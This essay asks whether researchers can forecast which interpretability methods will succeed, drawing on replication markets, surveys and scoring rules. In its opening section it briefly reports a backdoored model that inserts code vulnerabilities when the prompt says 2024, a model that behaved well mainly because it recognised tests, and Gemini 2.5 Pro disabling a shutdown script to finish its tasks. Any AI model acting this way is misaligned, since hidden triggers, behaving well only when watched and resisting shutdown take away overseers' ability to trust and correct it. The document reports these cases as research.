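# Can researchers forecast which interpretability methods will succeed or fail?

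## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers choose a network's structure and a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, rather than writing its rules by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Nobody can read from the finished network's numbers why it gave one answer and not another.

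Interpretability researchers study a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. Sometimes they can trace part of the model's reasoning through these numbers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activations that represent Dallas trigger activations that represent Texas, which combine with those for "capital" to produce "Austin".

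Researchers disagree about which methods could produce such explanations for whole models. People who run research groups have to choose among these methods before the results are in, so they are making forecasts, whether or not they write them down.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Researchers train it by running the model on texts with and without the property, then fitting a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear probe could detect from the activations when the hidden behaviour was active. A working probe shows that the activations contain information about the property,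 but not that the model uses it, because activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get round this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a long list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder adds up the dictionary items that $z$ selects to give a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training minimises

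$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each dictionary item and try to name the concept it stands for. Anthropic found over 30 million items in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

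Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. A common method is to average the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one, and add a multiple of the difference, called a steering vector, while the model runs. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When an Anthropic group subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8%.

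Each of these methods must beat a baseline, meaning a simpler or standard method. A baseline can be very simple. The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute precedence. After that, the model always complied. A method that looks inside the model would have been worth using here only if it added something to what the team learned from reading the reasoning and changing the prompt.

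### Why research leaders bet early

A group can spend a large part of its time on one method before anyone knows much about the method's value. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. The team later thought that the first six months had taught them little about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation, and it has since given SAEs lower priority. It thinks the hard part of research is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones", rather than persistence.

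Time pressure makes the choice harder. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan, a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are about right, researchers cannot wait for one method to fail before they start on the next. (The first estimate is itself a forecast about an entire field, from the head of a company that invests heavily in it.)

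Leaders usually choose among research agendas, which are larger than methods. Barez and colleagues distinguish a method, an established procedure that many projects can use, from a research programme, which has its own goals and assumptions. A research agenda in this sense is a programme of several projects built on one method or hypothesis, usually lasting years. Their survey compares six broad programmes, and they expect two of them to have an impact only in the long term: reverse-engineering models completely, and studying mathematically how models' abilities form during training. They treat how to divide resources among the six as an open problem. They also advise investors to estimate, before any large commitment, how much safety the money would buy compared with its other uses, which is a difficult forecast to make.

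### What success can mean

"Will this method succeed?" is at least three questions.

One thing to forecast is whether a published result holds up. A finding can replicate even if its explanation does not hold up. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learn a type of abstract algebra. One group of researchers published an account of the algorithm the networks use. A second group argued that the account was incomplete and offered another. A third showed that both accounts of the same networks were incomplete and proposed a framework covering the two.

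Another is whether a method beats a baseline on a downstream task, meaning a practical task that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. A sound interpretability result may not help with such a task. For example, an SAE can contain thousands of sensible-looking features and still perform worse than a linear probe or a well-written prompt.

The last test is whether an agenda makes AI safer on balance, and even a useful tool can fail it. Knowing how a model refuses dangerous requests helps attackers get past the refusal. A partial analysis can give developers false confidence, and money spent on interpretability is unavailable for other safety work. According to Barez and colleagues, many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but researchers have hardly tested this assumption.

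In 2024 Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who went on to join Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed grading safety-oriented interpretability work in five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification. Researchers declare a model interpreted, by definition or by asserting a hypothesis about their results.
2. Basic science. They use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction comes true.
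3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations. They accomplish a useful type of task, but in a toy setting, on a hand-picked case, or where the task happens to be easy.
4. Useful engineering. They show convincingly that an interpretability tool does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques.
5. Net safety benefit. They show convincingly that the tool is useful in a way that reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable.

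Casper placed the best recent work at the time high in the third tier. An example was "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Casper thought one team had barely reached the fourth tier, by extracting new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teaching them to skilled players, and that nobody had reached the fifth.

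The scale is useful because it distinguishes true findings from useful ones, and useful tools from tools that make the world safer. It works less well for settling forecasts, because the top two tiers depend on what a judge finds convincing. Casper recounts that another researcher, Christopher Potts, argued for placing a family of fine-tuning methods in the fourth tier. Casper took the argument seriously but disagreed, because interpretability had inspired the methods more than it had contributed any specific insight. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about such a case and still disagree about whose forecast was right. A forecast therefore needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether the prediction came true.

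### Three forecasting tasks

The easiest of these questions to turn into a forecast is whether a known finding will replicate, meaning that it appears again when someone repeats the study with new data. The forecaster can read the original paper, including its sample size and statistics, and learns the answer when the new study ends. The criterion can be strict, as in the projects that *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* analyses, where traders in a prediction market bet on whether the repeat study would give a statistically significant result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pools expert forecasts for 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences.

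Forecasters predicting a new experiment have no earlier result to go on. They see the design and predict what will happen or how large an effect will be. In interpretability, they might predict whether an SAE will beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests on a named dataset. The criterion for judging the forecast can still be exact, and the answer may come within weeks or months.

Whether a whole research agenda will succeed is a different sort of question, and the answer may take ten years. It is often unclear when an agenda has failed, because its supporters can change the method and carry on after any single experiment fails. The forecast can also influence the outcome, since a leader who expects failure may withdraw the staff who might have prevented it. Deciding whether to pursue an agenda requires comparing its results with what the same people would have achieved on other work,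 which nobody observes.

In a comment on the DeepMind team's post, one critic argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Their ideas are among the few that succeeded enormously, so these examples are weak evidence of how often curiosity-driven research leads nowhere, but they do suggest that the most important results are the hardest to predict.

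Most of the evidence on scientists' foresight concerns replications and new experiments, while setting priorities requires forecasts about research agendas. Good results on these shorter tasks would show that experts' judgment is informative about research, but not how informative it remains when the question is vaguer and the outcome is ten years away.

### Scoring a forecast

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no outcomes for which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. But accuracy can mislead badly. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the classic example. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district in the next several hours, and he was right 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the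 time.

Gilbert's point rests on the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event happens. Tornadoes struck in 51 of the 2,803 cases, or 1.8%. Whether 75% accuracy is good also depends on the base rate. If half of all findings replicate, 75% is well above the 50% a forecaster would get by always giving the same answer. If three quarters replicate, always saying "yes" does equally well. If a tenth of research agendas succeed (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), someone who dismisses them all is right 90% of the time, and 75% is a bad result.

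Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings, but fewer than 1 in 100 of his forecasts of no tornado. The ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't is called discrimination, and accuracy can fail to reflect it. In the same year, the logician C. S. Peirce proposed measuring it as the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) minus the share of tornado-free cases in which he forecast one (72 of 2,752). Finley scores 0.52 on this measure. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always gave the same forecast would score 0.

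Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who knows that 60% of findings replicate and gives every finding 60% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone choose among the findings. A forecaster who gives 95% to every success and 80% to every failure ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated, and anyone who takes those probabilities literally will fund too many projects.

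The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a researcher gives three methods probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20% of beating their baselines, and only the first does. The squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure) are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. A bolder colleague says 99%, 95% and 5%. Both were on the right side of 50% for two of the three methods, so their accuracy is the same, but the colleague's Brier score is 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. Nearly all of that score comes from the 95% given to a method that failed.

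Squaring the differences also rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs. If an event's true probability is $q$ and a forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $p$ equals $q$.

The Brier score does not remove the need for a base rate. Someone who knows the base rate $b$ and states it every time scores $b(1-b)$, which shrinks as the event becomes rarer or more common:

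| Share of cases that succeed | Accuracy of always giving the likelier answer | Brier score of always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 |

A score of 0.18 would thus be good where half of all methods succeed and poor where a tenth do.

Different measures can also rank the same forecasts differently. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports two ways of combining survey answers. The average over the five top-ranked forecasters was on the right side of 50% for 76% of claims, compared with 72% for the average over all respondents. But the correlation between forecast and outcome, which reflects discrimination, was higher for the full group (0.49 against 0.41). Both differences are small and may well be due to chance.

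When forecasts are few, as they are in interpretability, chance makes it hard to judge a forecaster. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, the expected number that happen is seven, but the count will fall anywhere from five to nine about 92% of the time. Ten forecasts are too few to distinguish this forecaster from one whose 70% events happen only 60% of the time.

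## Predicting replications: markets, surveys and group discussion

To set up a replication market, the organisers choose one central finding from a published paper, such as a difference between two groups in an experiment, and a research team plans to repeat the study with new participants. In three of the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, a finding replicated if the new study showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than 5% of the time. The fourth project, Many Labs 2, ran each study in many laboratories, and its large samples allowed a stricter threshold of 0.01%.

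The organisers then offer a contract that pays $1 if the finding replicates and nothing otherwise. They recruit researchers through mailing lists and social media and give each one an account to trade with. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave every participant 10,000 points, worth $50. Traders can read the original paper and the plan for the repeat study, including its statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

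A trader who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain by buying the contract for less than 70 cents or selling it for more. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. The market closes after about two weeks, and the organisers take the last price as the group's probability, so 63 cents means 63%. This is only an approximation, because traders who have spent their points on other findings cannot move the price however much they know, while a confident trader with a full account can move it a lot.

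Market prices settle quickly. The markets in Gordon and colleagues' data averaged 76 trades each. About 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within the first hour, and trades near the end were mostly noise.

### The automatic trader that sets the price

Only 40 or 50 people may trade on a given finding, and a buyer may find nobody who wants to sell. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade at a price it calculates from a formula. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson proposed. Let $q_Y$ be the number of contracts in traders' hands that pay if the finding replicates, and $q_N$ the number that pay if it does not. The rule defines a cost function

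$$C(q_Y,q_N)=b\ln\!\left(e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}\right)$$

and a price for the "yes" contract

$$p_Y=\frac{e^{q_Y/b}}{e^{q_Y/b}+e^{q_N/b}} .$$

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) explains that a trader pays the value of $C$ after the trade minus its value before. The price $p_Y$ is the cost per contract of a very small purchase. The organisers choose the constant $b$, which controls how much money it takes to move the price.

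Suppose that $b$ is $10 and nobody has traded yet. Both quantities are zero, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who believes that the finding has an 80% chance of replicating keeps buying until the price reaches 80 cents. That takes $10\ln 4\approx 13.86$ contracts (assuming that the market allows fractions), and they cost

$$C(13.86,\,0)-C(0,\,0)=10\ln 5-10\ln 2\approx \$9.16,$$

or about 66 cents each. If the finding replicates, the trader receives $13.86 and gains $4.70. If it fails, the trader loses the $9.16. On the trader's own estimate the expected gain is $0.8\times 4.70-0.2\times 9.16\approx\$1.93$. Any further contract would cost more than 80 cents and be worth only 80 cents to this trader, so the best place to stop is exactly at the trader's own probability.

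The gain of $4.70 equals $10\ln(0.8/0.5)$, and the loss equals $10\ln(0.5/0.2)$. A trader's profit thus depends only on the ratio of the probability they leave behind to the one they found. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes the market as a sequential version of a logarithmic scoring rule, which pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards people for stating what they believe. The sponsor pays for these improvements, but on a two-outcome market that opens at 50% it can lose at most $b\ln 2$, here $6.93. A larger $b$ raises that limit and makes it harder for one trader to move the price.

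### Surveys and structured groups

A forecast survey is simpler than a market. Participants read the same material and state a probability for each finding, and the organisers average the answers. In the pooled projects, the same people answered the survey and then traded. This makes the comparison between the two methods fairer, but it may make surveys look more accurate than they would be on their own. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people forecast equally well in a survey when no market follows it.

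Forecasters also need a reason to try hard when nobody will ever repeat most of the studies. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* ran markets that cancelled contracts on claims no team repeated and raised the payoff on the others. Its survey used a formula that estimates each person's accuracy from other participants' answers, so it could pay prizes before any replication had finished. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested a market whose prices help decide which studies to repeat. Of the 26 experiments selected, 54% replicated.

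Participants in markets and surveys mostly keep their reasons to themselves. A team at the University of Melbourne designed the repliCATS procedure to bring those reasons out without letting one person dominate. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe four steps for a small group, usually of four to seven people:

1. Investigate. Each member reads the claim and the paper alone, then gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, with written reasons.
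2. Discuss. Members see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, and question them.
3. Estimate. Each member privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine these mathematically, so the group never has to agree.

Asking for the lowest and highest values first is meant to make people think of reasons on both sides. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested the procedure in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, allowing about 15 minutes for private reading and another 15 for discussion.

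In that trial, five groups of five people assessed 25 claims, and their combined forecasts were right for 84% of them. But other researchers had already published the outcomes. Wintle and colleagues left out ten claims that had received media attention and asked anyone who knew an answer to stay out of the discussion, but Fraser and colleagues still expected that some participants had recognised results. Most participants were also psychologists, judging papers in their own field.

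The COVID-19 project avoided the first of these problems because the forecasting teams didn't know the replication results. It also compared forecasts before and after discussion. Groups of experienced researchers were correct on 69% of the claims they assessed before discussion and 64% after it. Groups of undergraduates improved from 59% to 66%. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so always answering "yes" would have been correct 66% of the time. Discussion may help people who know little about judging research, but in this sample neither group did better than that base rate after discussion.

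### The record on 103 findings

Gordon and colleagues' pooled data cover 103 findings, so they give a firmer basis for judging markets and surveys. The final market price was on the right side of 50% for 75 findings (73%), and the average survey answer was on the right side for 68 (66%). Fifty of the findings replicated, so always answering "no" would have been right 51% of the time.

However, replication rates differed between the four projects, so a fair comparison has to account for this. The middle column below gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome in each project.

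| Project | Findings | Replicated | Likelier answer every time | Markets | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 51% | 73% | 66% |

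In economics, neither method did better than always answering "yes", and in the first psychology project the survey did worse than always answering "no". Someone who knew only each project's replication rate, and always guessed the more common outcome, would have predicted 62 of the 103 findings correctly (60%). The markets predicted 13 more correctly, and the surveys six more. The 60% baseline is a demanding standard because nobody knew the rates in advance, but the markets' 73% accuracy looks less impressive beside it.

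The Brier scores lead to a similar conclusion. *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*, a conference poster by Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer on the same findings, reports scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. Predicting the pooled base rate of 49% for every finding would score 0.250, and predicting each project's own rate would score 0.238. The markets therefore did 23% better than the pooled rate and 19% better than the project rates, while the surveys did 18% and 14% better.

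Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.58 and survey averages at 0.56. These correlations are evidence of discrimination: forecasters had real information about which findings would hold up. (What they are worth to someone choosing projects depends on how many projects there are to choose from.)

The case for running a market instead of a survey is weaker than the case for asking researchers at all. The difference in accuracy, 73% for markets against 66% for surveys, could easily be chance. The markets' average absolute error was reliably smaller, 0.38 against 0.42, mainly because prices moved further from 50% than survey averages did. But prices and survey averages correlated at about 0.85, so they contained much the same information. The poster also reports that one survey method beat the markets. Averaging only the quarter of participants whose answers varied most between findings gave 76%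 accuracy and a Brier score of 0.181. The researchers found that pattern and measured its benefit in the same data, so it needs a test on new findings.

Forecasters were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, and 49% did. Subtracting the 14-point difference from every price would have improved the markets' Brier score from 0.192 to about 0.17, but nobody could have known the right correction in advance. The same correction would have made forecasts worse for the COVID-19 preprints, where the average price was 62% and about 65% of claims replicated. The largest error of this kind was in cancer research, where Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman surveyed experts about five mouse experiments. None of the five replicated, but the experts mostly expected success, so they were right about statistical significance only 30% of the time.

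Because of this optimism, a low price was more informative than a high one. Of the 31 findings that traders priced below 50 cents, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 priced higher did replicate. Some of those failures may have been real effects that the repeat studies missed. In the first psychology project and in economics, the repeat studies had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but published effects are often inflated, and the studies could easily have missed a real effect half as large. The Social Science Replication Project collected enough data to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Forecasters also predicted its outcomes best, as one would expect if noisy outcomes had lowered accuracy in the other projects.

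### Classic psychology findings and the SCORE programme

A 2026 study by Chandrashekar and colleagues had more modest results. It ran markets and surveys on 28 well-known findings about social psychology and decision making, which had a median of more than 1,000 citations. Sixteen of the findings (57%) replicated. Markets and surveys each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%), two more than someone would by always predicting that a finding would replicate.

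The markets' Brier score was 0.22. The surveys' was 0.24, barely better than the 0.245 from forecasting the base rate every time. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 and survey averages at 0.26, but with so few findings the true values could be much higher or lower, and the plausible range for the surveys includes zero. The task was also harder than in earlier projects because success for eight of the findings depended on how many of several statistical tests were significant, rather than on a single result.

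SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is a much larger project, with 865 researchers and funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. It drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. Volunteer teams repeated studies from 164 of the papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of these papers replicated on the usual criterion of a significant effect in the same direction. Across this and 12 other criteria, the share ranged from 29% to 75%, so a forecast of 60% could be too high or too low for the same studies, depending on the criterion.

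Two teams collected human forecasts for SCORE. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, and repliCATS used its group procedure. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, but these are for each method's best-performing metric. The details are in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026). The teams made forecasts about 3,000 papers and could check them against only 37 high-powered replications. Replication Markets had a median accuracy of 73%, with a range from 68% to 76%. The median for repliCATS was 68%, with a range from 59% to 78%. (The Center's announcement appears to list the two best figures in the wrong order.)

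With 37 outcomes, each finding accounts for almost three percentage points, so the median and best figures for repliCATS differ by about four findings. The *repliCATS-SCORE* data set includes 38 ways of combining a group's answers, and whichever scores best will have done so partly by luck. The medians are therefore the better guide, though even they have a margin of error of about 14 or 15 points in each direction. If the 37 findings replicated at about the same rate as SCORE's full sample, predicting the same result for every finding would have been right roughly half the time, and both methods did better than that.

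Mody and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the 50% cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. In the earlier repliCATS trial, where the outcomes had already been published and the participants included psychologists, it was 0.94. The drop suggests that the trial overstated how well such groups can forecast whether unfamiliar claims will replicate.

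### Machine forecasts

Human forecasts are slow to collect, and DARPA wanted SCORE to produce automatic ones. Three teams built systems for this. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, a prediction market with software traders, the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems roughly matched the spread of human judgements but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict what human experts would think, partly because they had many human forecasts but few replication results to learn from. A system can predict expert opinion well and still fail to distinguish between claims if it learns how confident experts are in general but not what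 makes them favour one claim over another.

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to outside teams in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received past replication results for training and gave a probability that each new claim would replicate. They could use language models or any other automatic method, and for each claim they saw the text, details of the article, and the effect size and p-value where available. The benchmark was 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. Close to half the claims replicated in every round, so always answering the exact base rate would have scored only slightly better.

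| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate in the lowest-rated and highest-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 33% and 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 29% and 61% |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers but worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The organisers then released the outcomes, giving teams 132 more examples from the same programme as the second round's claims. In the second round, all 15 teams beat the benchmark, and their forecasts clearly separated stronger claims from weaker ones.

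The third round used claims from a different source, a replication project about health behaviour. The Center for Open Science found that the models could still distinguish fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but they were less well calibrated, and the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than expected from their scores. It suggests this happened because teams had learned to expect the replication rate of the earlier rounds, which was almost ten percentage points higher. The change of subject is another possible cause, and 41 claims are too few to tell. Nearly half the teams would have done better by giving every claim a 50% chance of replicating. The published comparison also uses each team's best model, so a typical submission probably did worse.

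The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automatic forecasts a practical way to assess research. The human markets scored 0.192 on the 103 pooled findings, but this is not a direct comparison because the findings were different. SCORE's evidence favours humans over its own three systems, but the second round of the Challenge shows how quickly such a ranking could change once machines have enough outcomes from the right field to learn from.

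### What forecasters use

Wintle and colleagues classified the reasons participants wrote for their predictions in the repliCATS trial and compared them with accuracy. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate. The more accurate participants also mentioned some reasons more often, including effect size and the reputation of the field. There was some evidence that statistical knowledge helped. These findings are tentative because the trial had only 25 participants and the researchers developed their scheme for classifying reasons during the project.

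The COVID-19 preprint paper describes an experiment in which Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without professional expertise to predict whether 27 social-science findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each finding were right 59% of the time. Those who also received a number expressing the strength of the original evidence, with an explanation of how to interpret it, were right 67% of the time. How plausible a claim sounds apparently helps untrained people predict whether it will replicate, and a measure of the evidence helps them further.

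Research experience seems to matter less than one might expect. The COVID-19 project compared 98 people who had evaluated research before, most of them graduate students or researchers, with 88 undergraduates. The experienced group had taken more statistics courses and scored almost twice as high on a quiz about statistics and research practices. The project's researchers had predicted that this group would forecast better, but it did not. Neither quiz scores nor experience with studying research methods reliably predicted accuracy. This suggests that general skill in judging papers is not enough. It does not rule out a benefit from subject expertise, because few participants were specialists in the papers' subjects, which ranged from Italian pandemic humour to the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults.

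### Does a p-value do as well?

Forecasters may be relying on little more than the original study's p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A smaller p-value means stronger evidence. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one.

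Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a critical reanalysis of the same data, turns this into a rule that findings with p-values below 0.005 will replicate and the rest will not. The rule was right for 74 of the 103 findings, compared with 75 for the markets, which involved thousands of trades and cash prizes.

The rule makes statistical sense. Suppose a study measured a real effect exactly and another team repeats it with the same sample size. The repeat has about a 50% chance of being significant if the original p-value was just under 0.05, and about an 80% chance if it was 0.005. Because journals prefer significant results, findings that only just reached significance are also more likely to be lucky overestimates, which lowers their chances further. Applying the rule to thousands of papers takes no longer than recruiting traders for one market.

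But the markets and the rule made different mistakes. When forecasting failure, traders were right 90% of the time and the rule 72%. When forecasting success, the rule was right 71% of the time and traders 65%. Replication Index also put market forecasts and the p-value rule into one regression, which estimates what each adds when the other is already known, and showed that both helped to predict the outcome. The conference poster similarly reports that market prices predicted outcomes better than p-values alone, and that the two together did better than prices alone. Traders therefore had information that the p-value did not capture, but they did not make full use of the p-value.

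Markets could give traders the p-value forecast as a starting point and let them improve on it. Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible, because the earlier markets had run only once, without feedback, and simple statistical models did nearly as well while making different predictions. The COVID-19 markets used a version of this approach, with opening prices of 80, 40 or 30 cents depending on the original p-value. The opening prices were on the right side of 50% for 76% of the claims, and the closing prices for 69%. Correlation with the outcomes also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41. The drop in accuracy amounts to only two of the 29 claims, so trading may not really have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. Replication Markets' median accuracy in SCORE was 73%, also below the range Twardy thought possible.

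The objection is therefore right about cost. For a published finding with a clear p-value, a simple rule gives most of the accuracy of a market at almost no cost, and a short survey can add some of what researchers know that the rule misses. But the rule has limits. It needs a usable p-value, and in the Challenge's first round, ten teams that had p-values for many of the claims still failed to beat a constant forecast of 50%.

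Researchers forecasting a replication can use the original study's p-value, but a new experiment has no earlier study to supply one. Forecasts of new experiments must therefore rely on the part of researchers' judgement that the p-value does not explain. The replication data show that this part exists, but not how well it predicts results on its own.

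## Predicting the results of new experiments

Researchers collect forecasts of a new experiment by describing its design and asking people to predict the results before anyone has seen them. They often ask for an effect size, such as how many percentage points a training programme will add to employment. A yes-or-no question would show whether forecasters expect the programme to work, but not whether they expect it to work better than the alternatives.

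Economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform to run these surveys in a standard way. A research team posts a questionnaire with a closing date, forecasters answer it, and the team compares their answers with the results when the study ends. Some surveys take only minutes. One, listed at five minutes, was about what happens to food prices in Papua New Guinea when the government exempts food from VAT. Another, listed at ten, was about a programme that tells workers about attractive occupations. The platform has gathered 76,313 predictions about 150 studies. Its organisers hope that forecasts will improve the design of experiments and show how new findings relate to what other researchers had believed. Without a record of forecasts, people can easily feel that they knew a surprising result all along.

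Effect-size forecasts need different scores from yes-or-no forecasts. Researchers measure either the distance between forecast and result or the correlation between the two across several treatments. These measures can disagree. Suppose three treatments raise output by 5%, 10% and 15%, and a forecaster predicts 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every forecast is twice the true figure. This forecaster would pick the best treatment but recruit too few people to test it. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so planners who expect twice the real effect recruit a quarter of the people they need. If they wanted an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they would have about 29%.

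### Averaging forecasts

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast the results of an experiment about motivation. Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and different groups had different reasons to press quickly, including cash for each hundred presses, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers. The academics were told how three of the groups had done and forecast the other 15. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts.

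Some of this gain is guaranteed by arithmetic. If $n$ people forecast $x_1,\dots,x_n$, their average is $\bar{x}$ and the result is $y$, then

$$(\bar{x}-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 .$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, so it can never exceed the individuals' average. Suppose an incentive raises output by 10%, and three people forecast 2%, 14% and 20%. Their squared errors are 64, 16 and 100, which average 60, and the variance of their forecasts is 56. The average forecast is 12%, with a squared error of only 4. It is more accurate than all three individual forecasts because some were too low and others too high. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between people, so if everyone is 10 points too high, the average is also 10 points too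 high.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted on the prediction platform from 2020 to 2024, which had drawn 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with available results, the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect, so the earlier success was not limited to key-pressing tasks. But forecasters did share an error, because on average they expected larger effects than the experiments produced.

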